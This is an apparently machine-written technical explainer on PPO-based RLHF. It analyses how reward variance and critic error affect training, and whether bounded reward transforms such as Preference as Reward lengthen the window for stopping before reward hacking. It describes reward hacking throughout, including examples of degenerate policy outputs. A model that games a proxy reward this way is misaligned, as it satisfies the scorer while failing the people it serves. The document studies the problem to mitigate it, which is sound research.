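# Variance reduction in PPO-based RLHF and the window for early stopping before reward hacking

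## PPO-based RLHF, reward hacking and the early-stopping window

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers first train a second network, the reward model, on those judgements to score any response. They then adjust the language model by trial and error until its responses score higher, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The score is a proxy reward for the quality of the response, which is impractical to measure at that scale. The proxy and the quality rise together for a while, but after that, more training often makes the model worse.

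Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with ordinary PPO for one pass through about 33,000 prompts. Another language model then compared its responses with those of the model before PPO. In the January 2026 version of the paper, the trained model won 0.10% of these comparisons after a correction for response length. The best checkpoint saved earlier in training had won 70.48%.

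PPO had produced a clearly better model and then ruined it. Stopping in time would have saved the model, but the period when it is good may be short, and nobody knows in advance when it will come. Fu and colleagues argue that bounding the reward, which means mapping the proxy reward into a fixed finite range before PPO uses it, lowers the variance of the training signal, which steadies PPO and so lengthens this period. Their own transform, Preference as Reward (PAR), is one such bound. Evidence that bounding helps can easily be mistaken for evidence that it helps by reducing variance, and telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how PPO works.

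### From preferences to a score

Later work largely copies the pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. Contractors write good answers to prompts, and the developers fine-tune a pretrained model to imitate them. The later stages start from this supervised model, and the developers keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, for comparison. Contractors then rank several responses to the same prompt, and the developers train the reward model on the rankings. PPO comes last and needs only prompts, because the reward model scores the responses. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for imitation, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO.

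The reward model rests on an assumption about preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the proxy reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $\phi$ the reward model's weights. The probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$ over pairs of a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$.

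This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged, so a proxy reward of 4 means nothing by itself, and the InstructGPT team shifted its scores until the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The difference between two responses' scores is the predicted log odds that the higher-scoring one is preferred. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, 3 to 95%, and 5 to 99.3%. Increasing the difference from 5 to 10 therefore adds less than one percentage point to the predicted preference, yet in PPO on the raw score it adds as much reward as an increase from 0 to 5.

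The reward model's scores are also wrong fairly often. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and Fu and colleagues' reward model picked the preferred response in roughly 70% of held-out pairs. Those pairs resembled the model's training data, but PPO will produce text that differs from it.

### From a score to an update

During PPO, the language model is called the policy, $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$. It samples a response of $T$ tokens, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, and the reward model scores the whole response. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a short summary for which the reward model's raw output was −4.87 at the first token, 0.24 at the closing question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-sequence token. PPO used only the 0.65. Outputs at earlier tokens were almost always negative,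 regardless of which model had written the text, so they are a poor guide to the quality of a partial response.

One number for dozens or hundreds of token choices is thin guidance. The other ingredient arrives at every token: a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The reward at token $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r_{\text{RL}},$$

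where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, the indicator $\mathbb{1}[t=T]$ equals 1 on the last token and 0 elsewhere, and $r_{\text{RL}}$ is the reward that PPO receives for the response. In ordinary PPO $r_{\text{RL}}$ is simply the proxy reward; a bounded reward transform changes this term and nothing else in the formula. The log ratio is positive where the policy makes a token likelier than the reference model does. Summed over a response and averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratios give the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, or KL distance for short, a measure of how far training has moved the policy.

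The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The InstructGPT team said it included the penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a $\beta$ of 0.05, lowered to 0.0325 with larger reward models on the view that better reward models are harder to exploit. Fu and colleagues used 0.005. Reward models differ in scale, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable, but such a light penalty may partly explain why their ordinary run went so far astray.

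The return from token $t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards from there to the end,

$$G_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,l-t} r_l,$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues set it to 1.0 in the January version of their paper and 0.999 in a later one. At such values every token in a response of ordinary length inherits nearly the same final score, so a fine opening sentence shares the blame for a bad ending.

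To sort this out PPO trains another network, the critic. Given the prompt and the text so far, $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$, the critic outputs a prediction $V_\alpha(s_t)$ of the return, and its weights $\alpha$ follow from a squared-error loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{critic}}(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\big[(V_\alpha(s_t) - G_t)^2\big].$$

The critic usually starts as a copy of the reward model. The policy update uses it to compute an advantage, an estimate of how much better a token choice turned out than the critic predicted. The simplest estimate is $G_t - V_\alpha(s_t)$, which is noisy because the return $G_t$ depends on every later token.

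An estimate's variance is its mean squared distance from its own average, and its bias is the gap between that average and the true value. Suppose the continuations of a half-written response score 0 or 4 with equal probability, so that its expected score is 2. The score of one sampled continuation is an unbiased estimate with a variance of 4. A critic that always outputs 2.5 has zero variance and a bias of 0.5, so it is much closer than a single sample. But averaging a hundred samples reduces the variance to 0.04, for a typical error of 0.2, while averaging a hundred of the critic's outputs still gives 2.5. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, call bias "more pernicious" than variance for this reason, because enough data averages out noise but not a constant error. A reward model that consistently overrates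 some kind of response has the same problem.

Their estimator, which PPO adopted, trades one fault against the other. It starts from the one-step surprise, the change in the critic's prediction after one more token plus any reward received on the way:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{\,l-t}\, \delta_l,$$

with $V(s_{T+1}) = 0$ after the last token. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives back $G_t - V(s_t)$, noisy but with no bias from the critic. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves $\delta_t$ alone, which is much less noisy and exactly as biased as the critic. Fu and colleagues used 0.95. That sounds close to 1, but over a long response it is not: the final score enters the advantage of a token 20 places from the end with a direct weight of about 0.36, and of a token 100 places from the end with a weight of 0.006. In long responses, then, most tokens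 learn about the final score almost entirely through the critic, and a bad critic is a serious matter.

Many implementations, including that of Fu and colleagues, next normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch standard deviation. The division removes any overall scale in the advantages before the policy update, so it already provides some of the benefit that one might credit to a bounded reward.

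The update itself raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Let $\rho_t(\theta) = \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t \mid s_t)$ be the ratio of a token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that generated the batch. PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big],$$

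usually with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Once a token with positive advantage has become 20% likelier, making it likelier still earns nothing; for a token with negative advantage the same holds at 20% less likely. If an update has moved a token in the wrong direction the clip does not apply, and the objective still pushes it back. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ the average was 0.82. Without any clip or penalty it was −0.39, worse than acting at random.

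The result comes from robots, not language models, but it explains why people associate PPO with stability and where that stability ends. The clip restrains how far the policy moves within one batch. The updated policy then generates the next batch and becomes the new "old" policy, so the clip doesn't prevent many small steps in the same bad direction. It also doesn't check whether the advantages are correct, so it still allows a 20% change in the probability of a token whose advantage has the wrong sign.

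### Hacking, collapse and the window

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) defines reward hacking as optimisation that reaches high predicted reward without correspondingly high true utility, and treats it as a problem of acting on a misspecified model. Experimenters look for the point where the proxy reward diverges from the score of a stronger "gold" reward model, which stands for the real objective. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls that divergence under PPO "the canonical signature of reward hacking". Where no gold model is available, a judge's win rate or human ratings can stand for true quality. Here, reward hacking means the phase of a run in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

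Reward hacking can produce strange responses. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, one policy was asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and defence and produced incoherent text about nebulae, celestial gardens and silicon. Another was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with that of a trip to Las Vegas, and it praised the beaches at length but gave no comparison.

In reward collapse, unlike in reward hacking, the proxy reward and true quality fall together. In a later version of the paper, Fu and colleagues report both failures in a single run of ordinary PPO on the larger Gemma2-9B. Reward hacking occurred from about step 1,500 to step 2,500. After about step 2,600, the proxy reward also fell, and the win rate went to zero.

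The distinction matters because variance is a much more plausible cause of collapse than of reward hacking. In a collapse, the proxy reward falls even though PPO is trying to raise it, which is what one would expect from noisy advantages and an inaccurate critic. In reward hacking, the proxy reward rises as the policy learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, and this would still happen with a noiseless gradient, possibly faster. The two may still affect each other. Hacking can lead the policy to produce text unlike anything the critic has been trained on, and large erratic updates might push the policy into a region that a steadier run would have reached only later. But if lower variance prevented collapse and left hacking unchanged, that would be a narrower result than "mitigates reward hacking" suggests.

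Fu and colleagues do not promise to abolish hacking. They consider it unavoidable if training goes on long enough, and in the later version they concede that PAR has a limited effect on the quality of the best checkpoint. The benefit they claim is a wider choice of acceptable places to stop, which they call a tolerance window. To compare windows one needs a number for the tolerance. Let $Q(k)$ be the true quality of checkpoint $k$, let $k^*$ be the best checkpoint of the run, and choose a tolerance $\tau$. The early-stopping window is the unbroken stretch of checkpoints around $k^*$ on which

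$$Q(k) \ge Q(k^*) - \tau.$$

Suppose ten checkpoints win 52, 60, 66, 70, 69, 67, 61, 45, 20 and 5% of their comparisons. With a tolerance of 5 points, the window runs from the third checkpoint to the sixth, and with a tolerance of 10 points, it runs from the second to the seventh.

The definition compares a run only with itself, so a method that never gets far above its starting point can still have a wide window. The width is therefore not very informative without the height of the peak. The width also depends on the unit. Halving the learning rate will roughly double the window in training steps, although the policy may pass through the same sequence of states. The window might not widen at all when measured in KL distance.

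Measurement error also matters when setting the tolerance. Fu and colleagues evaluated a checkpoint every tenth of an epoch on 256 test prompts, and a 70% win rate on that many prompts has a standard error of about 3 points. A tolerance much smaller than that would pick up noise in the judging.

A wide early-stopping window helps only if training stops inside it, and people do stop runs this way. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping when a detector flagged reward hacking produced better models than training with a standard reward model and a KL penalty.

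### The claim as a chain

Fu and colleagues argue that a bounded reward lowers the variance of returns, which makes them easier for the critic to fit. In their account, a steadier critic gives steadier advantages and therefore steadier policy updates, so the policy keeps performing well for longer. Each step needs its own kind of evidence, and they present the part about the critic as a hypothesis.

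The claim that bounding the reward limits the variance of returns can mostly be established mathematically, and anyone who runs PPO can also check it by logging the variance.

Fu and colleagues show a smaller and smoother critic loss under PAR than under ordinary PPO, and attribute it to the bound on the reward. A smaller loss does not by itself show that the critic predicts better, because squared error depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by ten would cut the loss a hundredfold even if the critic's predictions were no better. A fairer measure is the share of the variance in returns that the critic accounts for, $1 - \text{Var}(G_t - V(s_t))/\text{Var}(G_t)$, which does not depend on scale.

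For the step from reward to advantages there is a partial argument in *S2T-RLHF* (2026). With a single terminal reward $R$ and $\lambda = 1$, it gives the bound

$$\text{Var}(A_t) \ge \gamma^{2(T-t)}\,\text{Var}(R) - 2\gamma^{T-t}\,\text{Cov}(R, V(s_t)).$$

Early in training the critic's output hardly tracks the reward, so the covariance is small and the variance of the reward dominates. The bound weakens as the critic improves. It describes advantages before any normalisation, and it does not apply directly at $\lambda = 0.95$, because the final score then reaches most tokens through the critic. One result in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* is also hard to reconcile with this link. The reward models had very different output ranges, and PPO proved "quite robust to such variation". If spread in the reward were enough to destabilise PPO, some of those runs should have suffered. Experiments that change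 the critic or the advantage estimate but keep the reward fixed test this part of the chain best, and they can record the variance of the gradient and the KL distance covered per update.

The argument depends most on the claim that steadier updates lengthen the early-stopping window, which is also the hardest claim to test. Testing it requires a measure of true quality, which rules out any study that reports only training curves. Fu and colleagues also provide a competing explanation. They observe that responses with very high proxy reward are the most prone to hacking, and a bounded transform flattens out in that region, so further proxy reward adds almost nothing to the training reward. This saturation would lengthen the window even if PPO had no noise, because the policy would have little reason to go where the reward model is wrong. Replacing a raw reward with a bounded one changes both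 the noise and the incentive, so that experiment can't show which one mattered. Separating them requires either a run with less noise and the same incentive (using larger batches or a better critic, for instance) or a run with a bounded reward and enough zero-mean noise added to restore the old variance. If the window stays long in the second kind of run, variance was not the cause.

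## How variable rewards unsettle PPO in theory

Suppose PPO has collected 32 responses, and the critic predicted a return of 3 for each. Thirty-one of the returns are near 3, typically 2 or 4. The other response has a return of 14 because it contains a phrase that the reward model badly overrates. For simplicity, this example treats each response as a single choice with a single return and leaves out the KL penalty for now. The return of 14 gives its response an advantage of 11, which immediately affects the policy update. The same return also changes the critic, which PPO uses to compute advantages for later batches.

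### One extreme score in the critic

PPO fits the critic by squared error, so the gradient from one response is

$$\nabla_\alpha \big(V_\alpha(s)-G\big)^2 = 2\,\big(V_\alpha(s)-G\big)\,\nabla_\alpha V_\alpha(s).$$

A return of 4 leaves an error of 1, and a return of 14 leaves an error of 11. Other things equal, the extreme response produces a gradient 11 times as large for the critic's weights and adds 121 times as much to the loss. The other 31 responses together add about 31, so one response supplies roughly 80% of the batch's loss. The ordinary errors also partly cancel because their signs differ, but nothing in the batch cancels the error of 11.

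Squared error is a reasonable choice all the same. It makes the critic estimate the mean return, and if one response in 32 really does score 14, the mean is about 3.34 and the critic should eventually settle there. The trouble comes on the way, because all prompts share the critic's weights. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on state $s$ changes the prediction at another state $s'$ by about

$$\Delta V(s') \approx 2\eta\,\big(G-V(s)\big)\,\nabla_\alpha V(s)\cdot\nabla_\alpha V(s').$$

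The product of the two gradients measures how similarly the critic treats the two texts. Suppose the step moves the prediction for the extreme response a tenth of the way to its target, from 3 to 4.1, and moves the prediction for a different prompt half as far, from 3 to 3.55. The true expected return on that prompt is still 3, so a response to it that scores 3.4 is better than average and should have an advantage of +0.4. Its advantage is now −0.15 instead, so PPO makes it less likely.

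Later returns move the critic's estimate back in smaller steps, because the error they correct is 0.55 rather than 11. If each similar prompt removes a tenth of the remaining error, halving the error takes about seven prompts.

PPO computes advantages with the critic from before the update. Schulman and colleagues explain why in their paper on advantage estimation. If the critic had already fitted the batch perfectly, there would be no prediction errors and the policy gradient would be zero. The distorted predictions therefore affect the policy one batch late. The delay can be longer in the implementation by Fu and colleagues, which stores four batches with their advantages and trains on one of them, so the policy can be trained on advantages from a distorted critic after the critic has recovered.

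### What a baseline removes

A wrong critic may bias the policy update or merely make it noisier, depending on how the advantage uses it. The simplest use is as a baseline, a number $b$ that PPO subtracts from the reward. Write $u = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the direction in weight space that makes response $y$ likelier, and $R$ for its reward. The gradient estimate from one response is $g(b) = (R-b)\,u$. Because probabilities sum to 1,

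$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = 0,$$

so the baseline contributes nothing on average, provided that it does not depend on the response sampled. It does affect the variance. Summed over all the weights,

$$\text{Var}\,g(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|u\|^2\big] - \big\|\mathbb{E}[R\,u]\big\|^2.$$

Only the first term contains $b$, and it is a quadratic. Setting its derivative to zero gives

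$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\,\|u\|^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\|u\|^2]}, \qquad \text{Var}\,g(b) = \text{Var}\,g(b^*) + (b-b^*)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|u\|^2].$$

*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) carries out this minimisation for the reward of a whole response, and *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (2018) does it for a baseline that varies with the state, as a critic does. The best baseline is an average reward in which responses with a long $u$ count for more. In practice, as *KL for a KL* (2026) notes, people use the plain expected return. The two coincide when the length of $u$ is unrelated to the reward, and then

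$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\|u\|^2\big] = \Big(\text{Var}(R) + \big(\mathbb{E}[R]-b\big)^2\Big)\,\mathbb{E}[\|u\|^2].$$

With a mean reward of 3 and a variance of 1, the bracket equals 10 without a baseline and 1 with a baseline of 3. Adding the score of 14 to the batch raises the variance to about 4.6, and the bracket becomes 15.8 without a baseline and 4.6 with the best one. The best constant baseline removes the noise that comes from the mean reward but leaves the noise that comes from the spread of the rewards.

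A critic works better than a constant baseline because its estimate can vary with the prompt and the partial response. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) splits the gradient's variance into parts due to the current action, everything after it, and the states the policy visits. A state-dependent baseline such as a critic reduces only the first part. If an early token gets an unusual score because of a phrase 50 tokens later, even a perfect critic at the early token cannot subtract the effect of that phrase.

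The quadratic formula also implies that a baseline half a point too high adds exactly as much variance as one half a point too low, but the two errors affect learning differently. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed this on a bandit problem, a task with a single decision, using three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Each baseline was tested in 15 runs of natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient to account for how each weight affects the policy. Some runs settled permanently on the 0.7 option when the baseline was half a point below the minimum-variance value. When it was half a point above, every run found the best option, though more slowly. A low baseline makes most sampled choices look better than expected, so the policy repeats whatever it happened to try, while a high one pushes the policy away from what it has just done.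 For PPO, this suggests that an extremely low score, which lowers the critic's estimates, may do more lasting harm than an extremely high one, and that measuring the gradient's variance would not reveal the difference.

### Lambda and the critic's errors

When $\lambda$ is below 1, the critic is more than a baseline, because its predictions also stand in for part of the reward still to come. Let $e(s) = V(s) - V^\pi(s)$ be the critic's error, with $V^\pi$ the true expected return under the current policy. Putting $V = V^\pi + e$ into the formula for generalised advantage estimation gives

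$$A_t = A_t^{\text{exact}} - e(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}(\gamma\lambda)^l\, e(s_{t+l+1}),$$

where $A_t^{\text{exact}}$ is what the estimator would return with an exact critic. The term $-e(s_t)$ was fixed before the policy chose token $t$, so it behaves like any baseline and adds only noise. The sum does depend on the token, because the token determines which states follow. That sum is the bias.

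At $\lambda = 1$ the sum vanishes. With $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty, the advantage is the final return minus the critic's prediction, $R - V(s_t)$. The earlier wrong prediction of 3.55 then does not bias the gradient, because it lowers the advantages of good and bad responses to that prompt alike and its effect cancels over many samples. But Fu and colleagues' PPO samples only one response per prompt, so the effect does not cancel within a batch. The variance of the advantage in this case is the sampling noise of the return plus the variance of the critic's error. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to decide when a critic is worth using.

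The drawback of $\lambda = 1$ is that it spreads the extreme score across every token in the response. If the critic predicts 3 throughout the response that scored 14, every token gets an advantage of 11, including the commas. PPO makes all of them more likely, and only other responses that contain the same tokens and get ordinary scores can undo this.

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the surprise mainly affects the advantages of tokens near the end, but once the critic has learned from it, earlier tokens are affected too. Suppose the critic has learned from the score of 14 that the overrated phrase predicts a high return, and so overestimates by $e$ the value of any text containing it. On another prompt, a token that starts the phrase 20 places before the end gets an extra advantage of $(1 - 0.95^{20})\,e$, or about $0.64\,e$. The policy can therefore learn to use the phrase even if the reward model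 gives that response an ordinary score.

A critic's error can bias the policy even if it is the same at every token. The critic makes no prediction after the response ends, so a critic that is uniformly too high biases the policy towards tokens that continue the response over the end-of-sequence token, and one that is uniformly too low biases it towards stopping.

What a lower $\lambda$ buys is less noise. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out why language models are a special case here: the next state is just the text so far plus the new token, with no randomness in between. With an exact critic, the one-step surprise $\delta_t$ is therefore the true advantage of token $t$, and every later surprise is noise as far as that token is concerned. Under an exact critic the surprises are also uncorrelated. If each has variance $v$ and $n$ tokens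 are still to come, the noise in $A_t$ has variance

$$v\sum_{l=1}^{n}(\gamma\lambda)^{2l}.$$

With 200 tokens remaining and $\gamma = 1$, this is $200v$ at $\lambda = 1$, about $9.3v$ at $\lambda = 0.95$, and zero at $\lambda = 0$.

If the critic were exact, $\lambda = 0$ would be the obvious choice. But in simulated robotics, Schulman and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0$ gave excessive bias and poor performance, and that values between 0.9 and 0.99 usually worked best. Their rewards were fixed formulas based on measures such as forward speed and joint forces, so the best range could be different for a learned reward model. Extreme scores add noise to the returns, which matters most near $\lambda = 1$, and error to the critic, which matters more as $\lambda$ falls.

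### Scale and shape

Fu and colleagues blame large rewards for unsettling the critic and, through it, the policy. Size alone cannot do this. Multiply the reward $r_{\text{RL}}$, the KL coefficient $\beta$ and the critic's output by the same positive constant $c$. Every per-token reward grows by a factor of $c$, and so do every one-step surprise and every advantage. If $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the advantages in the batch, the normalised advantage is

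$$\frac{cA_t - cm}{cd} = \frac{A_t - m}{d}.$$

The policy update is the same as before, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that many implementations add to the denominator. With $c = 10$, the variance of the returns rises a hundredfold without changing the policy.

In a real run, some settings have absolute units and are not rescaled with the rewards. The most important is the KL coefficient $\beta$. If the rewards grow tenfold and $\beta$ stays fixed, the penalty counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward, and the policy has a reason to move further from the reference model. This incentive would change even in a run with no noise. Conversely, a transform that squeezes rewards into a narrow range, such as a sigmoid, strengthens the penalty relative to the reward unless someone lowers $\beta$ to match.

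The right learning rate for the critic also depends on the scale of the rewards. PPO implementations usually use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size. Adam's steps are about the same size whatever the scale of the loss, so a critic whose targets are ten times larger has to move its output ten times as far with steps of the same size. Under plain gradient descent, the steps grow with the targets, but unevenly. If the targets and the last layer's weights are both ten times larger, the last layer's gradient grows tenfold and the gradients of the earlier layers grow a hundredfold. The limits on gradient norm and on changes in the critic's predictions are also fixed numbers, so they don't adjust to the scale of the rewards.

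For their main comparison of reward transforms, Fu and colleagues list a single value for each of these settings, including a critic learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$ and a maximum gradient norm of 5. Some of the difference between raw and bounded rewards could therefore come from settings that happen to suit rewards of smaller magnitude.

Normalisation does not change the shape of the distribution, and it lets the extreme score affect the other advantages in its batch of 32 even if the critic does not change. Without the extreme response, the other advantages average about 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so normalisation barely alters them. Including it raises the mean to 0.34 and the standard deviation to 2.15. Normalisation then turns an advantage of +1 into +0.30, −1 into −0.62, and +0.3 into a value slightly below zero, while the extreme response gets +4.95.

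If its score had been 1,000, its normalised advantage would hardly be larger, because the maximum in a batch of 32 is $\sqrt{31}$, or about 5.6. But the gap between the good and the poor ordinary responses would shrink from 0.93 to about 0.01, and the policy would learn almost nothing else from the batch. PPO actually normalises over all the tokens in a batch, often thousands, so the maximum is much higher, and at $\lambda = 0.95$ a handful of final tokens can dominate the update.

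Drift causes a separate problem, even without outliers. Training is meant to raise the proxy reward, so the critic's target keeps moving. If the mean return rises by 0.01 per update and the critic closes 2% of the gap each time, it ends up trailing by $0.01/0.02 = 0.5$. Subtracting the batch mean removes the part of this lag that all prompts share. Now suppose the policy has found something the reward model overrates on one kind of prompt, and returns there rise five times as fast. The critic trails by 2.5 on those prompts, and nearly every response to them gets a positive advantage. The low baseline described by Chung and colleagues therefore recurs where the policy has most recently learned to exploit the reward model. Critic error and reward hacking can reinforce each other in this way, though the effect may or may not be large in practice.

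### The safeguards already in PPO

The clip on the probability ratio has no effect on the first step of a fresh batch. Schulman and colleagues note in their PPO paper that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at the old policy, where every ratio equals 1. The first step therefore uses the advantages at full size, and the most extreme one influences its direction most. The clip also removes the incentive to move a ratio more than 20% from 1, but doesn't prevent such moves. Tokens share weights, so a step that favours one token can push another's ratio past the limit.

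Once the clip binds, it also undermines the argument that a baseline is harmless. That argument requires $u$ to average to zero, but Han and Hu show that this generally fails when $u$ is weighted by a clipped or truncated ratio. A constant shift in the reward then changes the expected gradient. PPO clips slightly differently, through a minimum, but a shift in the critic still changes which tokens have positive advantages and hence which ones the clip switches off. A critic that is wrong by a constant can therefore bias the policy even at $\lambda = 1$.

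Value clipping applies a similar idea to the critic. The version that Fu and colleagues use takes the larger of two squared errors:

$$\max\Big\{\big(V-G\big)^2,\ \big(\text{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-\Delta,\,V_{\text{old}}+\Delta)-G\big)^2\Big\}.$$

Suppose $V_{\text{old}}$ is 3, the return is 14 and $\Delta$ is 0.2. Once the prediction rises above 3.2, the clipped error is larger than the unclipped one and its gradient is zero, so the return no longer raises the prediction. Until then, the gradient reflects the full error of 11, so a single step can overshoot 3.2. The limit applies only to states in the batch and does not restrict how much the step changes predictions on other prompts. It also resets with each new batch.

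In an earlier paper, Schulman and colleagues used a less arbitrary limit. They restricted the mean squared change in the critic's predictions to a fixed fraction of its current mean squared error, so the limit does not depend on the scale of the rewards. However, outliers loosen it. In the batch of 32, the score of 14 raises the mean squared error from 1 to 4.75, which allows a proportionally larger mean squared change in the update where the critic should move least.

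Gradient clipping shortens the gradient when its norm exceeds a threshold but doesn't change its direction. If the 32 critic gradients point in unrelated directions, the extreme response makes up about 80% of the squared length of their sum both before and after clipping. Clipping protects against one enormous step, but it shrinks the contribution of the ordinary responses in the same proportion, so the critic learns less from them.

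### From a noisy update to a failed run

A standard result in optimisation, which Chung and colleagues quote, links the variance of the gradient to progress. For one step of size $\alpha$ along an estimated gradient $g$ of an objective $J$,

$$\mathbb{E}[J_{\text{new}}] - J \;\ge\; \Big(\alpha - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\big\|\mathbb{E}[g]\big\|^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\text{Var}(g),$$

where $\alpha$ here is the step size and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. More variance means less guaranteed improvement, and with enough variance the guarantee disappears. PPO stretches the assumptions, since the bound concerns an unbiased gradient and plain steps, and Chung and colleagues' own argument is that curvature and noise do not suffice to explain learning even in bandits.

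The objective $J$ is the training reward, so the bound covers progress on the proxy reward but does not cover true quality. It therefore supports the claim that noise causes reward collapse, but not the claim that noise causes reward hacking. The critic's bias might contribute to hacking, as in the example of the phrase the critic had learned to overrate.

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) states that noisy rewards corrupt value and advantage estimates and make training unstable. The algebra above shows that this can happen, but it can't show that real RLHF runs fail this way. It gives the direction of each effect, but the sizes in the examples are invented. How far one extreme score shifts a critic's predictions on other prompts depends on the overlap between gradients in a trained network, which nobody can derive on paper.

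Reward hacking could also come first, with the critic's errors growing as the policy's text becomes unfamiliar. The training log would show a rising critic loss and a failing policy in either case. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues left the relationship between value function error and policy gradient error as a question for future work. Without knowing that relationship, one cannot tell from the critic's loss curve how wrong the policy updates were.

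## What bounded rewards do to variance in theory

Preference as Reward (PAR), the bounded transform that Fu and colleagues recommend, takes the difference between the new response's score and the score of a response the model wrote before RL, and passes it through a sigmoid.

### Preference as Reward

For a prompt $x$, the policy writes a response $y$, and the frozen reference model writes a response $y_{\text{ref}}$ to the same prompt. The reward model scores both, which gives the proxy reward $r$ and the reference reward $r_{\text{ref}}$. The difference $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ is the centred reward, and PPO receives

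$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

If the reference response scores 2, a new response that also scores 2 gets a reward of 0.5. A score of 3 gives a reward of 0.73, and a score of 14 gives 0.999994. The reward always stays between 0 and 1.

The sigmoid is a natural choice of squashing function because the Bradley–Terry model already uses it to turn a difference in scores into a preference probability, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) sets out in a lemma. PAR's output is therefore the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference response. This probability depends on the reward model's accuracy, so it will be too high if the model overrates a phrase in the new response.

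The subtraction is necessary because the arbitrary constant in the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward model's scores leaves every predicted preference unchanged. But it would change a sigmoid of the raw score. If every response to some prompt scored 6 points higher, they would all land on the flat part of the curve, and PPO would learn little from that prompt.

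The slope of the sigmoid at a centred reward of $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$. It peaks at 0.25 when $z = 0$ and falls to 0.045 at $z = 3$ and 0.007 at $z = 5$. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so its centred rewards start near zero, where a given increase in $z$ raises the sigmoid reward the most. Fu and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want the reward to rise quickly at first and level off later.

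A single reference response may be unusually good or bad, so PAR can also use several. With $M$ reference responses,

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r - r_{\text{ref}}^{m}\big).$$

The average of the sigmoids is the new response's predicted win rate against the $M$ references. Fu and colleagues use ten references by default. If two references score 0 and 4, a new response that scores 5 earns the average of 0.993 and 0.731, which is 0.862. Subtracting the references' mean score of 2 and applying a single sigmoid would instead give 0.953.

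A length penalty in the implementation complicates interpreting the reward as a probability. Before applying the sigmoid, the pseudo-code in the January version subtracts 0.01 from the new response's score for every token beyond 300, but it doesn't apply this penalty to the reference rewards. A 400-token response therefore loses one point, which turns an even match into a predicted win rate of 27%.

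### Other transforms

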